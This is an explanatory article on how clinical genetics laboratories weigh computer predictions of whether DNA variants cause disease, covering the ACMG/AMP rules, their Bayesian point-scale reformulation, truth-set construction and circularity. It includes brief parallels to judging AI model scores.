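# How clinical genetics graded computer predictions as evidence, and what follows for AI judgments

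## How laboratories weigh evidence about a DNA variant

A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence. Variant classification is the step in genetic testing at which a laboratory decides whether a variant causes disease. *Clinical likelihood ratios and balanced accuracy for 44 in silico tools* (Cubuk, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) notes that sequencing a whole genome typically reveals more than 4 million variants in one person. The great majority do no harm. The laboratory is looking for the one or two that explain a patient's illness, which is usually a Mendelian (single-gene) disorder such as cystic fibrosis.

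Many of the hard cases are missense variants, which swap one amino acid of a protein for another. Some proteins still work after the swap, and others don't. For example, a laboratory might test a patient with a disease of the heart muscle and find a rare missense variant that nobody has reported before. It has no samples from relatives, and no one has studied the altered protein in an experiment. It does have REVEL, a program that predicts how likely a variant is to be damaging by combining the scores of several other programs. REVEL gives the variant 0.80 on its own scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't mean an 80% chance that the variant causes disease. The laboratory still has to decide how much weight to give the score as evidence, and whether it should change what the patient is told.

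### Five classes, and the trouble with the middle one

*Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (2015) sets out the rules for such decisions. Richards, Aziz and colleagues wrote it for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and a second US professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The guidelines sort variants into five classes: pathogenic (the variant causes disease), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign (the variant does not cause disease). A successor is in draft. ClinGen, the Clinical Genome Resource, whose expert panels classify variants in particular genes and diseases, offers a calculator for piloting it, but labels the tool as not for clinical use.

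"Likely" means more than 90% certainty, a figure that Richards and colleagues acknowledged was arbitrary. An earlier guideline from the International Agency for Research on Cancer had used 95%, but the group thought clinicians and patients would accept slightly more error. According to *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*, the group also judged that 90% was enough for a physician to act on and high enough to keep later downgrades infrequent. The same article cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories reported using the five classes. The percentage was more a goal than a measurement, since Richards and colleagues acknowledged that most variants lacked the data needed to calculate one.

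The class still affects patients' care. Doctors use pathogenic and likely pathogenic results to make diagnoses and to assess risk in healthy relatives and in reproductive testing, as *Taming the genome* describes. They can disregard a benign or likely benign variant. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) should not affect clinical decisions. The American Society of Breast Surgeons' *Consensus Guidelines on Genetic Testing for Hereditary Breast Cancer* gives the example of a patient with a VUS in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, whose care should not change because of that result.

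The uncertain class covers variants with a 10% to 90% probability of causing disease, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026). Some of these variants are very likely harmless, while others fall just short of likely pathogenic. Mighton and colleagues write that such variants can worry patients, leave clinicians uncertain, and lead to expensive follow-up. They can also lead to wrong treatment when someone assumes the variant is the cause or dismisses it too soon.

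VUSs are also common. Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023), in *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance*, reviewed the tests of 1,689,845 people at one company and found that 41% had at least one VUS. For 31.7%, a VUS was the only finding. Over the eight years of the study, laboratories reclassified 7.3% of the distinct uncertain variants, and about 80% of those changes were towards benign. A doctor who treated every VUS as harmless would therefore be right most of the time, but the upgrades towards pathogenic affected 17,206 patients, after an average wait of 22 months. Asian, Black and Hispanic patients had uncertain results more often than White patients, partly because population databases include fewer people of their ancestry.

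Missense variants made up 86.6% of the uncertain variants in that cohort. Predictors are attractive for these variants because they can score one the first time anyone sees it, when there may be little other evidence.

### The kinds of evidence

The 2015 guidelines list 28 criteria, each with a code and a grade. Evidence that a variant is pathogenic can be supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, while evidence that it is benign can be supporting, strong or, for one criterion, sufficient by itself.

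| Kind of evidence | Finding | Grade in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Population frequency | More than 5% of chromosomes in a population database carry the variant | Benign, sufficient alone |
| Population frequency | The variant is absent from large databases | Pathogenic, moderate |
| Family data | An affected child has the variant, neither confirmed parent has it, and there is no family history | Pathogenic, strong |
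| Family data | Several affected relatives share the variant | Pathogenic, supporting, or higher with more relatives |
| Laboratory assay | A well-established test shows damage, or no damage, to the protein's function | Strong, in either direction |
| Location (code PM1) | The variant lies in a mutation hot spot or a critical protein region | Pathogenic, moderate |
| Computer prediction (codes PP3 and BP4) | Several predictors agree on damage (PP3) or on no effect (BP4) | Supporting, in either direction |

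A second set of rules combines these grades to classify the variant. One strong and one moderate finding are enough to classify it as likely pathogenic, as are three moderate findings, or two moderate and two supporting ones. Classifying a variant as likely benign takes less evidence, since two supporting findings are enough. If the evidence conflicts or fits none of the combinations, the variant is classified as uncertain.

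These grades came from expert opinion. The working group collected classification protocols from eleven laboratories, drafted a scheme, sent it out for comment and polled a workshop of more than fifty people on how much each criterion should count. Most workshop respondents preferred a points system, but the group declined to adopt one because fixed points would have implied a quantitative understanding of each criterion that the science did not yet support. The scheme therefore ranked "supporting" below "moderate" without specifying how far below.

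### What the 2015 rule did with predictions

Under the rule for computer predictions, a laboratory ran several programs on the variant. If they all agreed that the variant was damaging, the laboratory applied PP3, one item of supporting evidence, and if they all agreed that it was harmless, the laboratory applied BP4. If the programs disagreed, it did not use the predictions as evidence. The laboratory could apply either code only once, however many programs it ran, and was never to classify a variant on predictions alone.

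Richards and colleagues had good reasons to give predictions little weight. Most programs were right for only 65–80% of known disease variants. They tended to label harmless changes as damaging and were less reliable for variants with mild effects. Performance could differ greatly between genes, and few developers had tested their programs on well-established pathogenic variants. Many programs also used the same data, chiefly how well a position is conserved across species, so matching predictions from several programs were not independent evidence. The group also advised laboratories to keep individual scores and words such as "damaging" off patient reports, because doctors unfamiliar with the programs' limits would probably misread them.

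The rule did not specify which programs to run or which scores counted as "damaging". The guidelines list sixteen programs for missense variants but give no cut-offs. REVEL, which came later, is not on the list. Cubuk and colleagues tested three ways of reading a REVEL score, drawn from recommendations, the literature and common practice. One sets the line between tolerated and damaging at 0.5, another sets it at 0.7, and the third treats everything from 0.4 to 0.7 as undecided. A score of 0.60 is therefore damaging on the first reading, tolerated on the second and no evidence on the third. Stenton and colleagues (2024) attribute inconsistent classifications between laboratories to this freedom to choose programs and cut-offs.

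Because the rule required programs to agree, and each added program is another chance of disagreement, a laboratory that consults five programs will find usable evidence less often than one that consults two. *Interpreting rare missense variants in ABCB4 using ACMG recommended in silico tools* reports five predictors' results for nine variants in one gene. All five predictors agreed on four variants, and the other five variants got no computational evidence in either direction. For one of those, SIFT and Vasor predicted damage, while AlphaMissense, a newer predictor, rated the variant benign. The rule did not take into account which of the three had the better record on such variants.

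Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, concluded that the rule could overstate the strength of computational evidence in some cases and understate it in others. That seems right, because agreement among programs is a poor measure of how often they are correct, and a single grade for every agreed prediction treats a borderline score the same as an extreme one.

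### How often the predictions decided the class

In *Evaluating the impact of in silico predictors on clinical variant classification*, Wilcox, Sarmady and colleagues (2021) tested how often the lowest grade of evidence affects a variant's classification. They used 727 missense variants, nearly all from twelve ClinGen expert panels. They counted how often the experts had applied PP3 or BP4, then removed the code and reclassified the variants using the remaining evidence.

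The experts had used PP3 or BP4 for more than half of the variants: 429 of 727 (59%) by the preprint's counts, and 55% in the 2022 journal version. They used PP3 400 times and BP4 29 times. Removing the code changed the class of 66 variants, 15% of those that had one. Of the pathogenic variants with PP3, 21 of 149 (14%) dropped to likely pathogenic, and of the likely pathogenic ones, 36 of 147 (24%) became uncertain. Nine of 14 likely benign variants (64%) also became uncertain, and none of the seven benign variants changed class.

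The change from pathogenic to likely pathogenic may make little difference to a patient. The other 45 changes matter more because they move a variant from a class that a doctor can use to one that a doctor should not use. The 64% is based on only fourteen variants, but a high figure is unsurprising because the rules require only two supporting findings for likely benign, so losing either one can change the classification.

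Two panels, one on phenylketonuria and one on a group of developmental disorders called RASopathies, supplied nearly half the variants, so these percentages may not hold for other diseases. The exercise also measured only how often a prediction was decisive, so it does not show how often predictions were correct. The experts never applied BP4 to a variant they ended up calling pathogenic or likely pathogenic, but the predictions had helped determine those classifications, so this is weak evidence that the predictions were accurate. Wilcox and colleagues did establish that a grade chosen by consensus was changing real classifications, which made it worth checking whether the grade was right.

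### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

To do that, one needs a way of stating what a piece of evidence is worth, and probability theory has a standard one. It begins with the prior probability, the probability that the variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence in question. The evidence then contributes a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the finding is if the variant is pathogenic than if it is benign. Bayes' rule joins the two, and it takes its simplest form in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

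posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 10 of 100 variants are pathogenic, the prior probability is 10% and the prior odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. If a predictor gives a high score to 80% of pathogenic variants and 40% of benign ones, the likelihood ratio of a high score is 80 divided by 40, or 2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Counting the variants gives the same result, because 8 pathogenic and 36 benign variants have high scores, so 8 of the 44 high-scoring variants, or about 18%, are pathogenic.

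Cubuk and colleagues, following a later mathematical reading of the guidelines, also equate "supporting" evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2. Under the 2015 rule, then, an agreed prediction raises the probability that a variant causes disease from 10% to roughly 18%. But in their tests on five cancer genes, REVEL scores between 0.8 and 1.0 had a likelihood ratio of 6.74 relative to scores below 0.7, which would raise the same 10% to 43%. We can't assume that this ratio holds for the heart patient's gene, but if it did, the 2015 rule would leave much of the score's evidence unused. Even then, the prediction alone could not classify the variant, because getting from 10% to 90% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 81.

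A high detection rate proves little on its own. If a program flags 90% of pathogenic variants but also 80% of benign ones, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so a flag barely changes the probability that a variant is pathogenic. Cubuk and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the combinations of program and cut-off they examined wrongly flagged more than half of the benign variants.

The probability that a variant is pathogenic depends on the prior as well as the likelihood ratio. Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in a reference set of disease genes were pathogenic, which gives prior odds of 0.046. Earlier work had assumed 10% for variants that turn up in clinical sequencing. With the lower prior, a ratio of 6.74 raises the probability to only 24%. Richards and colleagues had made the same point without numbers when they urged extra caution about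 variants found by chance in healthy people. A score of 0.80 can therefore be equally strong evidence in two people whose variants have quite different probabilities of being pathogenic.

Anyone who receives a verdict from an AI system must also decide how much weight to give it. If a language model rates a document 0.80 for signs of fraud, that number is on the model's own scale. To use it, a reviewer needs to know how common fraud is among such documents and how much more often the model gives that rating to fraudulent documents than to honest ones.

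## Putting all evidence on one numerical scale

The 2015 guidelines ranked the grades of evidence but did not quantify them, so a laboratory that had measured a likelihood ratio of 6.74 for a REVEL score could not tell whether that was supporting, moderate or strong evidence. Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, assigned a number to each grade. They took the 2015 rules for combining evidence as given and worked out what number each grade would need for those rules to agree with Bayes' rule, without measuring how well any kind of evidence performs. Such numbers might not have existed, because the 2015 committee had not considered Bayes' rule when drafting the guidelines.

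### From words to likelihood ratios

The spacing between the grades comes from a repeated pattern in the rules, in which two items of one grade can replace one item of the next grade up. One strong and one moderate item make a variant likely pathogenic, and so do three moderate items, where two moderate items replace the strong one. One strong and two supporting items also suffice, with the two supporting items replacing the moderate one. Likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply, so if two moderate items are equivalent to one strong item, the strong ratio must be the square of the moderate ratio.

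Tavtigian and colleagues assumed only that each grade equals the grade below it raised to some fixed power, and tried different powers in a spreadsheet. At a power of exactly 2, they found seven pairs of pathogenic combinations with equal values and ten such pairs of likely pathogenic combinations. No other power they tried produced more than one equal pair.

Once the spacing is known, the value of one grade fixes the others. Call the likelihood ratio of very strong evidence V. Strong evidence is then the square root of V, and moderate evidence the fourth root, so one strong and one moderate item together are worth V^(3/4). This combination is among the weakest that earn the label "likely pathogenic", so it should bring the probability to 90%. From a 10% prior, that takes a likelihood ratio of 81. Solving V^(3/4) = 81 gives a V of about 350, and the lower grades follow by taking square roots:

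- very strong = 350
- strong = √350 ≈ 18.7
- moderate = √18.7 ≈ 4.33
- supporting = √4.33 ≈ 2.08

Evidence that a variant is benign gets the reciprocal, so a supporting benign item has a ratio of 1/2.08, or 0.48.

The 10% prior had three justifications. A laboratory that tests a panel of relevant genes might find about ten variants, one of which causes the disease. Earlier studies had measured roughly the same proportion for missense and some other variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2. The guidelines also imply a prior of at least 10%, since a variant with no evidence counts as uncertain, and the uncertain class begins at 10%.

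The value of 350 for very strong evidence depends on choices that the 2015 rules leave open. With a prior of 25%, the likely pathogenic and likely benign rules can both hold with very strong evidence worth only 81, which makes strong evidence 9, moderate 3 and supporting about 1.7. With very strong evidence at 350, the same rules hold for any prior from 10% to 32%. The value of 350 comes from choosing the lowest prior in that range, 10%, and then the smallest ratio that works with it.

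### Two rules out of order

Tavtigian and colleagues could now calculate a probability for every combination in the guidelines. The six in the table show where the rules fit and where they don't. The points in the second column come from a later version of the scale, which gives supporting evidence 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8.

| Combination | Points | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability from a 10% prior | Class in 2015 |
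|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, one moderate | 6 | 81 | 0.900 | Likely pathogenic |
| Three moderate | 6 | 81 | 0.900 | Likely pathogenic |
| One strong, two moderate | 8 | 350 | 0.975 | Likely pathogenic |
| Two strong | 8 | 350 | 0.975 | Pathogenic |
| One very strong, one moderate | 10 | 1,514 | 0.994 | Likely pathogenic |
| One strong, three moderate | 10 | 1,514 | 0.994 | Pathogenic |

If "pathogenic" means at least 99% certainty, the 2015 rules give a weaker combination of evidence a higher class than a stronger one. Two strong items give less than 99% certainty but are classed as "pathogenic", while one very strong and one moderate item give more than 99% but are classed as only "likely pathogenic". Changing the prior or V can't fix this, because any change that raises two strong items above 99% also raises the other combination.

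The other 16 of the 18 combinations fitted, and Tavtigian and colleagues concluded that the 2015 framework was "fundamentally sound". Of the two misfits, they worried more about the one with two strong items, because they thought overstating a variant's pathogenicity was more likely to cause a serious clinical error than understating it. They suggested that laboratories ask for one more moderate item or two more supporting ones. Even one extra supporting item would bring the probability to 0.988, which they thought was arguably close enough. *Re‐evaluation of missense variant classifications in NF2* shows that the UK's 2020 guidelines corrected both rules. Under those guidelines, one very strong and one moderate item make a variant pathogenic, and two strong items need further support.

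Laboratories could also use the numbers to weigh conflicting evidence. The 2015 guidelines had not defined how strong a contradiction had to be to make a variant uncertain. With likelihood ratios, a benign finding divides the odds of pathogenicity. If a variant has two strong items for pathogenicity and the computer predictors agree that it is harmless, the prediction counts as one supporting benign item (BP4). The probability falls from 0.975 to 0.949, and the variant is likely pathogenic. A second supporting benign item lowers it to 0.900. One strong benign item, in place of the two supporting ones, would lower it to 0.675, well inside the uncertain range. A weak prediction therefore lowers the probability a little but can't cancel much stronger evidence by itself. Tavtigian and colleagues thought that most laboratories already interpreted the rule on conflicting evidence in much this way.

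### Why points add

Multiplying by 2.08 and 18.7 is awkward at a laboratory bench. Tavtigian and colleagues therefore turned the scale into points in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020). The number of points is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with 2.08 as the base:

points = log(likelihood ratio) ÷ log(2.08)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so laboratories can add points instead of multiplying ratios. Benign evidence gets the same points with a minus sign.

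To turn a point total back into a probability, one raises 2.08 to that total and multiplies the resulting ratio by the prior odds, which gives the new odds. Suppose a variant starts at a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Three points give a ratio of 9 and even odds, a probability of 0.50. Six points give a ratio of about 81 and odds of 9 to 1, or 0.90. Ten points give a ratio of about 1,514 and odds of 168 to 1, or 0.994.

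Garrett, Durkie and colleagues (2020), in *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes*, used the points to subdivide variants of uncertain significance (VUS). They wrote for a network covering the 25 genetics laboratories and clinical services of the UK and Ireland. The national guidelines there give each point total a nickname. A variant with one point is an "ice-cold" VUS, with an 18.8% probability of being pathogenic. Two points make it cool (32.5%), three tepid (50%), four warm (67.5%) and five hot (81.2%). A hot VUS needs only one more item of supporting evidence to become likely pathogenic, and Garrett and colleagues recommended that a team of specialists discuss whether to report such variants in well-studied cancer genes.

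Points can also grade evidence that falls between the old categories. The REVEL ratio of 6.74 from the five cancer genes comes to 2.6 points, against the single point that the 2015 rule allowed for any agreed prediction. *The PS4-Likelihood Ratio Calculator* (Rowlands, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from case-control data, which compare how often a variant appears in patients and in people without the disease. If 10 of 10,000 patients and 2 of 10,000 controls carry a variant, this counts as strong evidence under the 2015 rule. If only 9 patients carry it, the result misses the rule's statistical cut-off and counts for nothing. The paper's calculation, which compares a fivefold or greater increase in the odds of disease with no increase, gives the two results 4.8 and 3.9 points, so one fewer patient lowers the score by only 0.9 points.

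The next edition of the standards will use points. In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) have already worked out which predictor scores should get three points, a level the 2015 grades lack. Some of the finer detail may be lost again, because the scoring method in ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, the draft data format for the new edition, rounds fractions down.

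### Where the classes begin and end

The class ranges on the pathogenic side have stayed the same since 2020, while those on the benign side have moved.

| Class | 2020 point system | UK cancer laboratories, 2020 | Draft fourth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | 10 or more | 10 or more |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Uncertain | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
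| Likely benign | −1 to −6 | −1 to −5 | −1 to −3 |
| Benign | −7 or less | −6 or less | −4 or less |

*Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility, applied the 2020 ranges, which follow from the arithmetic. Tavtigian and colleagues had set the limit for "benign" at a 0.1% probability of causing disease. With a 10% prior, a score of −6 points gives a probability of 0.14%, just above the limit, and −7 points gives 0.07%. The UK laboratories start the benign class at −6 because they round 0.14% down to 0.1%.

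The full set of ranges for the draft fourth version comes from ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning document for a variant interpretation program. The drafters' own test cases, published in Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues' *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, agree with it. In those cases, a variant with −4 points is benign, variants with −3 and −1 are likely benign, one with 0 is uncertain, variants with 7 and 8 are likely pathogenic, and one with 11 is pathogenic. None of the cases has a total of 6, 9 or 10, so ELLA's document is the only support for the classification of those totals.

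The draft makes it much easier to call a variant benign. At −4 points the probability of disease is about 0.6%, several times the old limit. Calling a variant benign now requires the same certainty as calling it pathogenic, about 99.4%.

The boundary between uncertain and likely benign is the most awkward one. A variant with no evidence has 0 points and a probability of 10%, which is the bottom of the uncertain range. One supporting benign item halves that to 5% and makes the variant likely benign, whereas the 2015 rules required two such items. A classification based on one item rests mostly on the prior and very little on what the laboratory has found out about the variant. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* instead starts likely benign at −2 points, so a variant with −1 point stays uncertain. In the pilot of the draft standards, classifications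 resting on −1 point drew some of the most frequent objections.

### The same grade at a different prior

The value of every grade depends on the 10% prior. Pejaver and colleagues repeated the derivation with their own estimate, 4.41%. One strong and one moderate item must still raise the probability to 90%, but the odds now start at about 1 to 22. Reaching 9 to 1 therefore takes a combined ratio of about 195, up from 81. Very strong evidence must now have a ratio of 1,124, strong 33.53, moderate 5.79 and supporting 2.41.

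A finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 is therefore strong evidence on the 2018 scale but only moderate on the scale of Pejaver and colleagues. A ratio of 5 drops from moderate to supporting. Each finding is equally informative on both scales, but the second scale requires a higher ratio for each grade because it assumes a lower starting probability and the rules still require the same number of items of evidence.

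Someone who reads that a score is "strong" evidence therefore needs to know which scale the label comes from. If a predictor gets the label at 33.53 and a laboratory counts it as four points on the 2018 scale, where four points stand for 18.7, the laboratory understates the evidence, which is a fairly safe mistake when the aim is to avoid false diagnoses.

The opposite mistake is to apply the ordinary class ranges where the prior is much lower than 10%. Six points, which should mean a 90% probability that a variant is pathogenic, give only 79% from a prior of 4.41%. From a prior of 1% they give 45%, so a variant labelled likely pathogenic would more probably be harmless. Reaching 90% from there takes ten points, the total that normally classifies a variant as pathogenic. This happens when a laboratory sequences a person for one reason and finds a variant in an unrelated gene. Garrett and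 colleagues state that their ranges hold only for a prior of about 10% and that such additional findings need more points, but they do not say how many.

A prior of 4.41% also conflicts with the original derivation, in which Tavtigian and colleagues argued that the prior could not be below 10% because the guidelines class a variant without evidence as uncertain. At 4.41%, such a variant would count as likely benign before anyone had examined it, though no laboratory would report it that way. In practice, "uncertain" also covers variants that nobody has studied, whatever their probability, and a probability alone cannot distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. Tavtigian and colleagues said they had accepted the guidelines' assumptions for their analysis and that later work should test approaches that drop them.

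### What the scale takes on trust

Multiplying the ratios or adding the points is correct only if each item provides information that the others do not. Tavtigian and colleagues list independence as their first assumption and do not test it. Two strong items that rest on the same facts could be worth little more than one, which would make the true ratio closer to 18.7 than to 350. In response, Garrett and colleagues listed pairs of evidence that laboratories may not combine.

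The scale also gives every item in a grade the same value. For example, a laboratory assay that shows damage to the protein and a new variant in an affected child with unaffected parents both count as strong, so both get 18.7. Tavtigian and colleagues call this a reasonable simplification that may be wrong. They say it is easy to correct, because anyone who measures a different value can put it into the equation. Under the 2015 system, each new level of strength would have required a large set of new combination rules.

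A more basic objection is that the whole scale comes from expert rules, not from outcomes. The rules fit Bayes' rule closely, which shows that the 2015 committee weighed the grades consistently against one another, but not that the grades were right. If the committee had given every kind of evidence twice the weight it deserves, the combinations would have fitted just as well.

Rescoring old classifications with points cannot settle this either. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* describes rescoring 6,606 variants that expert panels had classified. The points changed the class of 299, or 4.5%. Among 1,773 pathogenic variants, 79 became likely pathogenic and 43 became uncertain. The points reproduced most of the panels' decisions, but both methods start from the same evidence and largely the same opinions about its strength.

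Tavtigian and colleagues argued that the numerical scale made the grades testable, not that it proved them correct. They asked others to check the weights against experimental data and to test whether real priors fall between 10% and 32%. In the 2020 paper, they named two weaknesses of the points: they lock in a narrow range of priors, and they hide the probability theory underneath. They considered the points useful as long as people keep the underlying theory in mind. They had already warned that their calculator was no substitute for expert judgment.

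This answers the objection well for any kind of evidence whose likelihood ratio someone has measured. Points are then only a unit, and six measured points mean a ratio of 81 whatever the committee that wrote the rules believed. The objection still applies to evidence that has kept its grade from 2015. If a laboratory adds a measured prediction to an unmeasured moderate item, the total looks equally precise throughout, even though half of it may be opinion.

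One change in the draft fourth version shows how large the error can be. In 2015, a variant's absence from population databases counted as moderate evidence that it causes disease, which the 2018 scale translates into a likelihood ratio of 4.33, or two points. According to ELLA's document, the draft gives it zero points. A variant classified as likely pathogenic because of one strong piece of evidence and its absence from the databases would fall from six points to four, and its probability of being pathogenic would fall from 90% to 67.5%, without any new evidence about the variant.

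## Building a set of known answers

Measuring a likelihood ratio requires a truth set, which is a collection of variants whose correct class is already known. A flawed truth set makes the measured ratio less reliable, so the labels have to be right. The predictor's developers must not have trained it on these variants, and laboratories must not have used the predictor to classify them. The variants in the truth set should also resemble those that laboratories find hard to classify, and nearly all of the set should have scores from the predictor.

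Pejaver and colleagues built three sets of variants for ClinGen from two public databases. ClinVar collects variant classifications submitted by laboratories and expert panels. The Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD) records how often each variant occurs in a large sample of people, but not whether it causes disease.

### Three sets and their filters

The group used a calibration set to find score thresholds. It built the set by filtering all of ClinVar as of December 2019, and about 2% of the database passed the filters.

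| Filter | Variants left | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| None (all of ClinVar) | 503,332 | |
| Keep missense variants with a definite class and at least one review star | 39,111 | Undecided, disputed or undocumented labels |
| Drop genes with no known pathogenic variant | 24,941 | Easy benign variants from genes that may not cause disease |
| Drop variants from the predictors' training data | 11,970 | Testing a predictor on answers it was trained on |
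| Drop variants with a population frequency of 1% or more | 11,834 | Easy benign variants that frequency alone can settle |

The final step also removed the training variants of one more predictor, MPC. The first filter removed 92% of ClinVar. Of the later filters, the one for training data removed the most, 52% of the variants that reached it.

Of the 11,834 variants, 5,705 are pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 6,129 are benign or likely benign. Most of the labels are the less certain "likely" kind. On the pathogenic side, 78% of the variants are only "likely pathogenic", which allows an error rate of up to 10%. If one label in ten were wrong on both sides, a perfect predictor would flag 90% of the variants labelled pathogenic and 10% of those labelled benign. Its measured likelihood ratio would be only 9, less than half of what strong evidence requires on the 2018 scale. The real error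 rate is probably lower, but random mistakes in the labels make a good predictor look worse than it is. The problems in the rest of this section mostly make predictors look better than they are.

The validation set contains 9,114 variants from 2,197 genes. Pejaver and colleagues took them from the December 2020 release of ClinVar, applied the same criteria as for the calibration set and removed any variants already in it. They needed new variants because thresholds can fit chance patterns in one set and then fail on another.

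The gnomAD set has no labels. Pejaver and colleagues used its 363,894 variants, from 3,640 disease genes, to see how often each score occurs in the general population and to estimate the prior. A sequencing error in one person looks just like a very rare variant, so they required more sequencing reads for variants seen in only one or two people and left out repetitive stretches of the genome where reads are hard to place. They also removed the predictors' training variants and anything listed in ClinVar, then thinned the remaining 1.1 million variants to an average of 100 per gene.

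### Two forms of circularity

Circularity means testing a predictor on cases or labels that helped to build it. In *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) tested ten tools on five datasets and described two forms of circularity. In variant-level circularity, the training and test data contain the same variants, so a predictor can do well by reproducing answers it was given. In gene-level circularity, the two sets contain different variants of the same gene. Grimm and colleagues showed that a comparison that ignores these overlaps can rank an affected tool as the most accurate, even ahead of optimised combinations of several tools.

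*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* demonstrated variant-level circularity by comparing seven predictors on data that overlapped with their training sets and on data that did not. All seven did notably better on the overlapping data, and their ranking changed too, so a laboratory that relied on the overlapping data could have picked the wrong tool.

Gene-level circularity is less obvious. Suppose two genes have 100 known variants each, of which 90 are pathogenic in gene A and 10 in gene B. A program that calls every variant in gene A damaging and every variant in gene B harmless is right 90% of the time. It flags 90 of the 100 pathogenic variants and 10 of the 100 benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 9, or three points. But within either gene its likelihood ratio is 1, because it gives every variant there the same result. A doctor whose patient has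 a variant in gene A therefore learns nothing from the program's prediction.

Something like this seems to affect FATHMM, one of the tools that Pejaver and colleagues calibrated. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* used two public test sets. In one, all the variants in a given protein have the same label, and in the other, each protein has both pathogenic and benign variants. FATHMM's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guesses, was 0.327 on the first set and 0.183 on the second, where knowing the gene is not enough to determine the label. The two sets come from different sources, so other differences may explain part of the drop.

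The filters of Pejaver and colleagues remove a predictor's training variants but leave other variants from the same genes. Stricter options are to drop every such gene, measure performance separately within each gene, or keep equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from every gene. These remedies can leave much less data. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, discuss a community test of 60 predictors on 10,456 variants. When the organisers repeated their analysis with labels balanced within each gene, they had only 2,140 variants from 504 genes left.

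Removing the variants that a test set shares with a tool's training data requires a list of the training variants, and some developers can't publish one. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a comparison of tools for a heart muscle disease, reports that REVEL and FATHMM were trained on pathogenic variants from the Human Gene Mutation Database, whose licence prevents disclosure. Two of REVEL's developers, Joseph Rothstein and Weiva Sieh, removed the overlapping variants for Pejaver and colleagues. An outsider could not have done this, and anyone who builds a truth set for a language model faces the same difficulty.

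### Predictors built on other predictors

REVEL and BayesDel are meta-predictors, programs that take other programs' scores as input. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* counted 13 of the 25 tools it tested among REVEL's inputs. If one of those tools was trained on a variant, its score for that variant may already contain the answer. That answer then carries over into REVEL's score, even if REVEL's developers never trained it on that variant.

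Pejaver and colleagues therefore also removed the component programs' training variants where they could get them, including those of MutPred, VEST3 and MutationTaster. Training data that a tool inherits from its components can be hard to spot from the tool's description. Livesey and Marsh count CADD among the predictors trained on clinical labels because one of its inputs, PolyPhen-2, was trained on them.

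### Labels that predictors helped to decide

A harder problem remains even if no predictor was trained on any variant in the truth set. Laboratories use predictions when they classify variants, and those classifications become ClinVar's labels. A test against those labels therefore partly compares a predictor's output with labels that its own predictions helped produce.

The effect can make a worthless program look useful. Suppose a program flags half of all variants at random. Of 200 pathogenic variants, 100 have enough other evidence to be classified and 100 are one point short. The program flags 50 in each group, and the laboratory counts a flag as the missing point for the variants that need one. The 50 variants still one point short stay uncertain, so the builder of the truth set leaves them out. The truth set now has 150 pathogenic variants, 100 of them flagged. If the same happens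 with 200 benign variants, where the absence of a flag supplies the missing point, the set gets 150 benign variants, 50 of them flagged. The program then appears to flag 67% of pathogenic variants and 33% of benign ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which is almost enough to count as supporting evidence even though the flags are random.

Real labels also depend on predictions, though less than this. About a quarter of the likely pathogenic variants that Wilcox and colleagues retested became uncertain without the prediction, and a truth set would then have excluded them. The share may differ across ClinVar, where many laboratories submit labels. But likely pathogenic variants, which are the most exposed to this effect, make up most of the pathogenic side of the calibration set.

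A predictor can benefit from contaminated labels even if no laboratory has used it. Livesey and Marsh (2026), in *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree*, compared ten leading predictors and found an average rank correlation of 0.84 between their scores. If a laboratory consulted REVEL when labeling a variant in 2019, a newer program that tends to agree with REVEL will also tend to agree with that label.

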